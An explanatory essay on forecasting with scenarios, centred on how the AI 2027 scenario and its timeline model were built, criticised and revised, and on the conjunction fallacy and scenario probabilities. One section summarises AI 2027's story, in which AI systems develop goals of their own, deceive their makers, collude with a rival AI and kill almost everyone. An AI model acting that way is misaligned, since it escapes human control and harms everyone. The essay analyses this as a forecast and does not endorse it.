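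Mistakes carry over, however, because a wrong guess about 2026 becomes a premise for 2027. The rule also tends to produce futures with too few surprises. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of that scenario's writers, gives the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who followed the rule strictly would never include such an event, because it is unlikely in any single month, but the chance of at least one over 30 months is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 percent. Lifland says the team tried to allow for this and probably still included too few surprises.

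### From a blog post to AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo used the method in August 2021 for "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year blog post. He worked almost entirely from intuition. He promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI hired him the next year and he could no longer speculate freely in public. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the sequel, AI 2027, on 3 April 2025.

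Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until the end, before scrapping the result and starting over. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

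The team's first version ended in disaster, though they had not set out to write it that way. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were. They wanted to give people in this branch plenty of time to make AI safe, but Lifland says they couldn't make the international politics believable. In the published version, a delay of a few months happens to be enough. Plan A has a long slowdown only because it assumes the political decision behind it.

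The story's five supporting studies influenced it to different degrees. Dean finished most of the computing forecasts early, and the team copied the numbers into the story. The study of AI systems' goals began as a list of possibilities, and the team chose the most likely one, although Lifland recalls giving it a probability of only 10 or 20 percent. The studies of when AI would automate coding and how fast it would then improve came later. By then, moving the story by a year would have meant rewriting much of it, so these two mostly explain the writers' reasoning.

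The 2027 date came before the model. It was Kokotajlo's median when the project began. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the story kept the 2027 date because he still considered 2027 the single most likely year and because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "it would be annoying to change".

### From coding agents to superintelligence

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that improve through 2025 and 2026 and begin to speed up its research. In early 2027 they can do nearly all its programming, and China steals the leading model. AI systems then take over the research itself and reach superintelligence within about a year. They also develop goals of their own, and someone leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. If it votes to keep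 racing, the AI builds successors that share its goals and spreads through the government and the economy. It makes a sham peace with China's AI, which is also disloyal to its makers, and in 2030 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design that works, and a small group of executives and officials ends up with most of the power.

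The automation of AI research drives everything else in the story, and it depends on a chain of assumptions. In 2024, Kokotajlo thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks, which require planning, noticing mistakes and changing course. Companies had done little training on such tasks, so he thought perhaps a hundred or a thousand times more training would be enough. If he was right, companies would soon have reliable coding agents. In the story, these agents make OpenBrain's software research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026, so it makes a year's progress in eight months. The next model arrives sooner, writes better code and shortens the wait for the one after it. Once AI can also choose which experiments to run, human researchers no longer determine how fast the research goes.

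Faster coding speeds up only part of research. If a project spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish, even instant coding only doubles its speed. Any more speed requires more chips, or an AI that learns more from each experiment. The story assumes that AI gets good enough at choosing experiments to sustain the acceleration.

### The model behind the date

The timelines study forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends a trend in coding time horizons found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The study uses the horizon for an 80 percent success rate, which it estimated at 15 minutes in early 2025.

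Each forecaster then chose the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose 10 years, and Nikola Jurkovic, his main collaborator on the study, chose a month and a half. They disagreed because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and nobody knows how much longer the horizon has to be to make up for that.

They also had to choose a curve. On an exponential curve the horizon doubles at regular intervals, every 4.5 months in the central estimate. On the faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the time needed for n doublings is

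T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10T, or 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in less than four years. Lifland gave each curve a 45 percent chance and left 10 percent for slower growth. Counting 2,000 working hours in a year, the two curves give:

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
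|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

The disagreement between the two forecasters shifts the predicted date by more than two years on the exponential curve and by eight months on the faster one. In the last row, which is deliberately absurd, an AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of human work would still become a superhuman coder before 2029.

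Finally, the model adds a few months for the AI to become cheap, then shortens the total time because AI speeds up research along the way. This speedup applies to both curves, so even the "exponential" one grows faster than exponentially.

### titotal's objections

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June 2025 by a pseudonymous computational physicist, criticizes the study and its code in detail, especially the faster curve. A Reddit user had already tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. If such a change barely affects a model's forecast, the forecast depends mostly on the shape of the curve and very little on the state of AI.

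The team gave weak reasons for choosing that shape. First, they thought the true trend was steeper because companies had begun to release models sooner after finishing them. titotal pointed out that this makes the trend flatter, since the older models were ready well before their release dates. Second, the team argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this because an amateur can find tutorials for a week's job, but a year's job takes experience, and AI depends heavily on having examples to learn from.

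METR's record had only 11 data points, too few to determine the shape of the trend. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the past data almost perfectly. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With six curves and a plausible-sounding reason for each, titotal could predict that the superhuman coder would arrive in less than a year, in ten years or never.

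Running the model backwards exposed another problem. It implied that AI research was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was 3 to 30 percent.

The study's second method, which the team preferred, relied even less on data. It started with a forecast of when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, which put the date between early 2026 and early 2027, but the code never used it. Each forecaster entered a range instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The write-up listed these ranges in a table, as titotal later acknowledged, but a reader could easily have thought that the curve produced the result.

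A sidebar in the story included a graph of METR's data with a curve rising steeply through it, and Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions online as new AI models came out. One data point was twice as high as it should have been, and the two earliest AI models were missing. According to the caption, each doubling got 15 percent easier, but the forecasting model used 10 percent. Someone had drawn the curve as a rough illustration instead of generating it with the forecasting model. After plotting real simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, Lifland agreed that the graph didn't represent them. This was the most damaging of the errors for general readers, who would have checked new AI models against a curve that didn't come from the forecast.

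### What the team conceded

The team thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward and dropped the argument about release dates. It published its full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, in December. Fixing the bug that caused the overestimate of AI's help moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder by nine months. Together, all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent.

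However, the team concluded that the 45 percent probability it had given to faster-than-exponential growth was too low. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, which exponential growth can never reach. The team also argued that long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that learns them for one long task can use them on others.

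Even if both arguments are right, they provide little evidence about timing. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, asked why the horizon should become infinite in 2027 and not in 2053. Lifland called this perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had set the curve mainly by intuition, asking himself how much harder one jump in task length is than another. He did this honestly, without looking at the date his answers implied.

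### A new model and three revisions

At the end of 2025 the group replaced the model with the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), in which AI first automates coding, then learns to choose experiments as well as the best human researcher, then improves itself. With Lifland's central estimates, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. In the new model, each improvement is harder to find than the last. Another year came from including the computing power that experiments need, a bottleneck the story had covered only briefly. Slower growth in chips and staff added a year, and revised estimates, mostly about time horizons, added the last one.

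The new model is still very sensitive to the curve, so titotal's first objection applies to it too. The model has 33 adjustable numbers, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one of them, the rate at which doublings get easier, can move the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

The group has kept revising its forecasts. The dates below are medians for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming:

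| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change largely to new measurements, which showed time horizons doubling about every four months, faster than the group had assumed. But Kokotajlo also made a judgment call that the measurements didn't require. He lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6, a new Anthropic model, had impressed him.

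In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. The other, which they prefer, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

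This method is easier to challenge than the old one. METR had measured an uplift of at most 1.2, in a study it considered biased downwards, while Anthropic's employees reported 4. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029 and starting from 4 gives September 2027, so even this large disagreement about current uplift changes the date by less than two years. The doubling time matters more, because a doubling time of ten months would make the wait twice as long. The group was encouraged that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, although they tried to do so before looking at the results.

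The forecasts changed again in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they now expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

### Acting on a flawed model

titotal had seen people base life decisions on AI 2027 and thought the model far too weak for that. People should instead choose plans that would survive extreme uncertainty about AI. The team replied that nobody can avoid relying on some estimate. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is paying a large cost now for a career that may last 40 years. If advanced AI arrives before graduation, the money is wasted. An applicant who ignores AI because it is speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away. The team would rather people combined a rough model with their intuition than used intuition alone, and it added that a plan isn't robust if it fails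 when AI comes early.

This is a good argument against ignoring AI, and an applicant needs only a rough probability to act on it. It is a weaker defence of this particular model. An applicant might stay away from law school if the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 were 55 percent but enrol if it were 30 percent, and correcting the model changed the estimate by that much. The team could also have warned readers more clearly that much of the study rested on the forecasters' guesses.

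### Other stories, other rules

The team also ran a contest for rival scenarios, and titotal responded with "Slopworld", a story about the dangers of mediocre AI. It is as concrete as AI 2027, but titotal said it wasn't a forecast. It assumes AI stays unreliable and explores what happens when people use it anyway. The story would not be refuted if its events never happened, so titotal could use it to warn readers about a danger without predicting when it would occur. Alexander also credits two earlier AI narratives, by L Rudolf L and Josh C, but considers AI 2027 more detailed and better supported by published research.

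The dates and numbers in AI 2027 also let its writers update the forecast. They estimate how fast the real world is moving through the story, then shift the remaining events to match. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75 percent. At 75 percent, an event 24 months into the story would happen after 32 months in reality. This calculation assumes that AI will follow the same route at a steady fraction of the story's speed, although the story itself depends on progress suddenly accelerating.

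## Why added detail makes a story seem likelier

A forecast written month by month contains dozens of events, and each one makes the whole story less likely to come true, though readers often have the opposite impression. A bare prediction that the United States and China will stop cooperating on AI safety in 2029 may sound far-fetched, but the break seems natural if the story adds that American investigators catch a Chinese company stealing a model that spring.

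The rule that cross-impact analysts use to check experts' answers, that two events together can't be more likely than either one, is called the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Every future that includes both the theft and the break also includes the break, and the two countries could break with each other for other reasons. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge A and B together to be more probable than B.

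### Linda and the invasion of Poland

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested more than 3,000 people on problems of this kind. The best-known problem describes Linda, a bright and outspoken single woman of 31 who studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, which breaks the conjunction rule.

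Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. They had another group rate each statement on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes less sense, and 82 percent still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Changing the first option to a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist reduced the error rate to 57 percent. When students chose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10, 56 percent picked the worse bet. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the error on the rating scale.

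Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by how well a description fits. Linda doesn't resemble a typical bank teller, and adding that she is a feminist improves the match. When the problem described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

A detail that supplies a plausible cause can make a story seem likelier, just as a good match can. In another problem, 58 percent of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the error rate fell to 29 percent.

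Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

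Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this design also rules out the explanation that the first group took "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", since nobody had mentioned an invasion to them. The design also resembles ordinary reading, because someone who reads a scenario rarely sees its ending listed separately for comparison.

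### Tidy histories and vivid images

The conjunction fallacy is easy to confuse with the narrative fallacy, Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term in *The Black Swan* (2007) for the habit of imposing causal stories on past events. After a bank fails, a journalist may pick out a reckless loan and an arrogant chief executive and make the failure look inevitable, although other banks with similar loans and executives survived. The journalist believes an explanation that the facts don't support, but doesn't break a rule of probability, as someone who commits the conjunction fallacy does.

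Vivid images are a separate influence. Someone who has just watched a film about a rogue AI may overestimate the danger because the scenes come easily to mind, even if the question concerns a single event with no added details. A dry style would reduce this effect, but it wouldn't prevent the conjunction fallacy, which occurred even with the dryly worded sentence about Poland.

### Experts who considered too many scenarios

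Scenario consultants offer to reduce clients' overconfidence, roughly on the theory that reading several detailed stories corrects for the misleading effect of reading just one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this idea in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of political and economic forecasts that ran for almost 20 years. He had some of his experts work through scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy.

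*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes an exercise in which experts judged whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for this simple question added up to 1, as they should. The experts then judged many separate combinations of separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility, and these probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

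Suppose an expert gives Canada a 90 percent chance of staying together and a 10 percent chance of breaking up. The expert then considers five ways it could break up, finds each one believable and gives each 5 percent. Those add up to a 25 percent chance of a break-up, but nothing has prompted the expert to lower the 90 percent chance of staying together, so the total is now 115 percent.

The effect was strongest among the experts who were usually best at forecasting. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, from "foxes", who combine many ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09 instead of 1. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2006) that foxes who specialised in the topic were the worst affected. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports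 that their accuracy didn't change. A common fix is to make people adjust their numbers to add up to 1, but even then the foxes' forecasts were worse than before and no better than the hedgehogs'.

A total probability above 1 is a mistake whatever happens in Canada, but the loss of accuracy is harder to interpret. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made people take a break-up more seriously would have hurt their scores. A similar exercise on oil prices in 1972 might have improved scores. Two topics are too few to show whether scenarios make forecasts worse in general or only when nothing dramatic happens.

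### Twenty steps at 90 percent

Critics of detailed AI stories use the conjunction rule to argue that such stories deserve little belief. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The story comes true only if every step in it happens.
2. Each step is uncertain. Even a good forecaster might give each one 90 percent.
3. The steps are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied.
4. Twenty steps at 90 percent each give 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.
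5. The outcome the story warns about is therefore unlikely.

In 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a harsher version of this argument in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He supposed that the story's catastrophic ending needed eight independent steps with a 5 percent chance each, which gives odds of about 1 in 26 billion. He called 5 percent generous but didn't estimate the steps individually, and the result depends almost entirely on that figure. At 50 percent each, the odds would be 1 in 256. Anyone who repeats the calculation also has to count the steps that have happened since 2025 as certain.

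Independence is the weakest assumption, because many steps in an AI story have a common cause. Imagine that AI research is either easy to automate or hard, with equal probability. If it is easy, each of the twenty steps has a 99 percent chance, and if it is hard, each has 81 percent. Any single step still has a 90 percent chance overall. But the chance of all twenty is now

½ × 0.99²⁰ + ½ × 0.81²⁰ ≈ 42 percent,

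more than three times the original answer. If the steps always happened or failed together, it would be 90 percent. Links can also lower the figure, for instance if early successes with AI frighten governments into stopping the later ones.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the problem with a real forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance of passing each. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 percent. Each victory had been evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver assumed, so the later probabilities should have risen. Trump also didn't need the sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, because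 he won enough delegates without it.

Arbital accepts that a low estimate of Donald Trump's chances in August 2015 may have been reasonable, since his nomination surprised many people. Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps is also sound if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. But people find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by each step, and they avoid numbers close to 100 percent, so the result tends to be too low. A twenty-step story has an even chance only if its steps average about 96.6 percent, which sounds overconfident to people who have read about forecasting errors. A sceptic can also lower the result by dividing the story into more steps.

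The argument also assumes that every step is necessary. A commenter on *Burdensome Details*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, observed that people who write detailed scenarios usually mean that something similar will happen, not exactly what they describe. If only five of the twenty steps are needed for the outcome, and they are independent, the probability is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Other routes to the same outcome would raise it. Some failures would only delay events, and Marcus acknowledges that a late step would push back the rest of the timeline.

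In his essay, Yudkowsky describes a futurist who predicts that China will reject a treaty on nanotechnology and start an arms race, and he asks how anyone could know it would be China. Evidence that an arms race is likely isn't evidence that China would start it. Writers who defend a detailed story as representing a whole class of futures should therefore state which events define the class. Otherwise they can count every correct detail as a success and dismiss every wrong one as an illustration.

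Another reply is that every specific future is improbable. An accurate description of 2026, written in 2021 in the same detail, would also have had a tiny probability. A low probability is therefore no reason to prefer one detailed story to another, and a fair comparison would be with equally detailed stories. But a minister deciding how much to spend on preparations needs the probability of the whole class of similar futures, which this reply doesn't provide.

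Together, these objections show that an unlikely story doesn't imply an unlikely outcome. The first four premises still give a good reason not to expect a story to happen exactly as written, even if 12 percent is the wrong figure. They apply equally to hopeful stories. A plan that needs twenty independent steps, each 90 percent likely to succeed, has an 88 percent chance of failing somewhere, although each step has only a 10 percent chance of failing. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios draw attention to one chain of likely steps and away from the many ways it could break, each unlikely on its own.

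### What the details can teach

Kokotajlo agrees that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, but he defended such stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Writing out a possibility in full sometimes reveals plot holes that the writer can't fix, and it can raise new questions. While writing his 2021 story about 2026, Kokotajlo reached a point where millions of people were talking to chatbots, and only then thought to ask what the chatbots would say about their own feelings and how companies would train them to answer. Stories also help people who argue about abstractions such as "fast takeoff" find out whether they disagree.

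These are good reasons to write a detailed story, but not reasons for readers to find it more probable. Kokotajlo adds that a writer may discover that each step "makes perfect sense" and decide that the outcome is more plausible than it first seemed. That is reasonable if the writer had thought there was no possible route to the outcome. But the forecasters were misled because the invasion of Poland also made sense as a step towards a diplomatic break.

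Some psychologists think the forecasters were more reasonable than they seem. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, argue that people normally expect to learn something from a description. In one experiment they reworded the usual problems to remove that possibility, and in another they taught participants beforehand about the mechanism behind a scenario. The effect shrank both times. On this view, the mention of Poland may have alerted forecasters to a route they had overlooked. The other group's estimate of 0.14 percent would then have been too low, because those forecasters hadn't thought of enough reasons for a break.

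This would make the Istanbul result a failure of imagination, which scenarios are meant to correct. But a forecaster who learns about a new route should also raise the probability of a break for any reason, to at least 0.47 percent. The explanation works less well for people who saw both statements about Linda and still chose the worse bet. Maguire and colleagues proved that the conjunction rule can fail for a measure of how surprising events are, but surprise is a poor guide to betting. In an earlier example from Tversky and Kahneman, hearing that a tennis champion lost the first set is more surprising than hearing that she lost it and won the match, but the first statement is still the safer bet.

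### Asking about the outcome first

The order and wording of the questions can prevent many of these errors. In a version of the heart-attack problem that asked for percentages, 65 percent of students gave the combination a higher figure than heart attacks alone. The error rate fell to 31 percent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Asking how many men out of 100, instead of what percentage, reduced it to 25 percent, and doing both reduced it to 11 percent.

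A planner can use the same order with a scenario. Before showing a minister the story about the stolen model, the planner asks how likely cooperation between the United States and China is to end by 2030 for any reason, and separately how likely such a theft is. If the answers are 30 and 20 percent, the chance of both happening can't be more than 20 percent. This may work less well than it did in the survey, because the students were picturing groups of men they could count. Tversky and Kahneman found the error much harder to remove in the Linda problem.

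Training may help too. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a project that gave forecasters less than an hour of training a year and considers it a rare case in which teaching people about biases improved their judgment. One version of the course taught scenario development, including the rule that all the options' probabilities must add up to 100 percent. Tetlock's foxes show that it may be too late to apply this rule only at the end.

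The minister would be safer writing down the first estimate and dividing it among the routes. The 30 percent might become 10 for a theft, 8 for a military crisis and 12 for everything else. If a new story describes a trade war that ends cooperation, its probability has to come out of the 12, unless the minister can explain why the original 30 was too low.

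## Plausibility, probability and whether scenarios need numbers

Many scenario planners ask only whether a scenario is plausible, meaning that it could happen, without estimating how likely it is.

Two equally plausible scenarios can differ greatly in likelihood. Suppose a large company owns 100 data centres and a small company owns one, and each data centre is equally likely to be hiding an illegal training run. A regulator picks one of the 101 at random to inspect. In one scenario the regulator catches the large company, and in another it catches the small one. Both scenarios have the same causes and nothing rules out either, but the first is 100 times as likely.

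In practice, people find it hard to keep plausibility and probability apart. In an experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues, participants gave much the same estimates whether the question used "plausible" or "probable". Yet when the "plausible" group were asked what the word meant, they distinguished likelihood from having coherent causes and a compelling story. People seem to understand the distinction but make little use of it when choosing a value. The participants were graduates working alone online, so experienced planners might do better. Still, a team that avoids the word "probable" to widen its thinking may end up with much the same futures as if it had used the word.

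### The case for leaving numbers out

Shell's planners refused to attach probabilities to their scenarios, and the Oxford school mostly follows them. Ramírez and colleagues describe a good scenario as "plausible, not probable" and hold that nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. But in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Ramírez and Selin (2014) criticise the habit of treating plausibility and probability as alternatives and look for ways to combine them.

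The main argument against numbers is that readers tend to neglect scenarios labelled unlikely. A manager who sees four scenarios marked 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent will probably plan for the first and forget the last, even if the last would bankrupt the company. The scenarios then become a forecast again, which Shell's planners were trying to avoid. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, reports this argument fairly although he disagrees with it. He adds the practical objection that teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely agree on its probability, so asking for numbers can divide a group that will later have to carry out the plan together.

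Assigning probabilities to scenarios also poses a logical problem, because the probabilities have to add up to 100 percent over a complete list of outcomes, and nobody can list everything that might happen with AI by 2040. A team that gives each of its four scenarios 25 percent leaves no probability for any other outcome. It could reserve 30 percent for "something else", but Derbyshire and colleagues point out that people could still be surprised by what is in that category.

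### Readers who supply their own numbers

Millett replies that managers don't treat unnumbered scenarios equally. In more than 100 projects, he saw teams and executives drift towards the scenario they found "most interesting", which was usually the one that suited the company's culture or hopes. Assigning probabilities makes them consider a likely future they would rather ignore. They also have to explain why they chose 40 percent rather than 10, which exposes assumptions that a story can hide. This is one consultant's experience, mostly with a method he helped to develop and sell, and he did not compare it with similar projects that left numbers out. He would omit probabilities when a team has little time or the managers distrust them.

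Leaving out the probability also does nothing to stop a detailed story from seeming likelier than it is.

The best-known dispute over whether scenarios need probabilities concerned the IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000, which it called "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". Climate projections based on them ranged from 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming over the century. The top of the previous range had been 3.5°C, so readers wanted to know how seriously to take the new figure. Some combinations of assumptions behind high emissions, such as rapid growth in both population and income per person, looked less likely than others.

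The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that without probabilities people would choose scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. According to the IPCC's report on mitigation (2007), other researchers soon offered numbers. One team estimated a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 4.5°C of warming. Another gave 35 of the scenarios equal weight, one of the practices Schneider had predicted, and estimated 1.7 to 4.9°C.

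Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that no sound method existed for producing such probabilities. Nobody could reliably say how likely a given population or economy was in 2080, and the climate might respond abruptly. The report's lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was accepted and documented well enough to pass review. The IPCC (2007) report on impacts describes their position as a claim of deep uncertainty, meaning that experts don't know, or don't agree on, how the system works, so a probability they supply may misrepresent how little they know.

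Schneider's side could answer that politicians would then make up their own probabilities with less skill. But expert numbers may not prevent this. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, argue that decision-makers tend to believe whichever experts' probabilities fit their existing values and priorities.

Schneider was right about how readers treat scenarios without probabilities, as the later use of RCP8.5 confirmed, but his opponents were also right that any figure for 2080 would rest largely on guesswork. A guess published with its reasons is at least easier to challenge than the equal weights that readers assume without noticing. Climate scenarios still rarely come with probabilities. EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) argues that this leaves policymakers unable to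 tell a remote danger from a pressing one, and investors unable to price assets, since a price depends on how likely each outcome is.

Whether scenarios need numbers also depends on who is reading. Parson (2008), in *Useful global-change scenarios*, notes that someone who manages a coast or a reservoir may want scenarios that already allow for the emission cuts governments are likely to make. The government deciding on those cuts needs a wider range, because its own decision is part of what is uncertain. An AI company planning its offices could likewise use a probability that the United States will require approval for large training runs, but that number would be of little use to a president deciding whether to require it.

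### How exact the number has to be

Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, but the loss occurs in only one scenario. If that scenario has probability p, doing nothing costs 100p on average. The precaution therefore pays, on expected cost, only if

100p > 10, or p > 10 percent.

The decision-maker only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 10 percent, but plausibility alone can't establish even that. Two equally plausible scenarios could have probabilities of 50 and 0.5 percent, giving expected losses of 50 and 0.5. The same precaution would be worth taking in the first case but not in the second.

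When a team gives no probabilities, readers who weight every scenario equally are still assigning them, and those probabilities depend on how many scenarios the team wrote. Suppose the regulator's loss occurs only in "Everybody's Model", the future with strong open-weight models and no approval rule. With four scenarios, equal weights give it 25 percent, and the regulator pays for the precaution. If the team had divided the same futures into sixteen scenarios, and the loss still occurred in only one, that scenario would get 6.25 percent and the regulator would not pay.

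Lempert and colleagues would start from the decision and ask how likely a future would have to be to change the choice. If the regulator's advisers give estimates between 15 and 40 percent, they can stop arguing, because all those figures justify the precaution. If their estimates run from 3 to 30 percent, the disagreement affects the choice and may be worth some research. Lempert and colleagues accept that the ordinary approach of estimating probabilities before making a decision works well for problems that science can define clearly.

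The 10 percent threshold also depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. If the precaution prevented only half the loss, the threshold would rise to 20 percent. If a loss of 100 would put the regulator out of business, it might sensibly pay 10 even if the probability were much lower. Where advisers can't say whether the probability is above or below the threshold, they can look for a strategy that does acceptably in every scenario.

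### Ranges instead of stories

One compromise is to assign probabilities to ranges of a quantity rather than to whole stories. Parson recommends this for emissions, where scenario teams had refused to say even whether the middle of their range was more likely than the ends, or how likely emissions were to fall outside it.

The regulator could do the same with its first axis. It might estimate an 80 percent chance that in 2030 the best open-weight model will be 3 to 18 months behind the best model of any kind, and a 5 percent chance that it will be more than two years behind. The four storylines would have no probabilities of their own, but readers could see that the two with a large gap describe an unlikely outcome.

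Parson's best argument is that numbers make it safer to include extreme scenarios. Teams often leave out the worst cases because putting them in a short list makes them look likely. The IPCC's 2007 projections of sea level, for example, excluded the loss of a major ice sheet. Labeling a scenario as a 1 percent risk lets a team describe it in full without seeming to predict it. Shell's followers, by contrast, feared that a low number would make people ignore the scenario. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether readers are used to preparing for rare disasters.

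### Scenarios as a source of questions

Philip Tetlock, whose experiments showed how scenarios can distort probability estimates, later proposed a way to use scenarios and probabilities together. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021), first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, suggests that planners imagine several futures and forecasters then estimate the probability of events that would show which one is emerging. *The Only Winning Move* (Mechanical Dolphin, 2020), an interview with Scoblic, calls these groups of testable predictions "question clusters".

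For "The Licence Office", in which open-weight models trail far behind and governments approve large training runs, a cluster might ask whether the US Congress will pass an approval law by the end of 2028, whether China will adopt one within a year of that, and whether the main publishers of open weights will hold back their best models. Each question has a deadline and a clear answer. Suppose the regulator gives this future a 20 percent chance, and thinks an American law by 2028 has a 60 percent chance in this future and 15 percent in the others. If the law passes, the probability of "The Licence Office" becomes

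(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50 percent.

The regulator still needed a first estimate of 20 percent, so question clusters don't remove the need to judge whole scenarios. But they give forecasters a record that others can score and a reason to change the estimate when events go against it.

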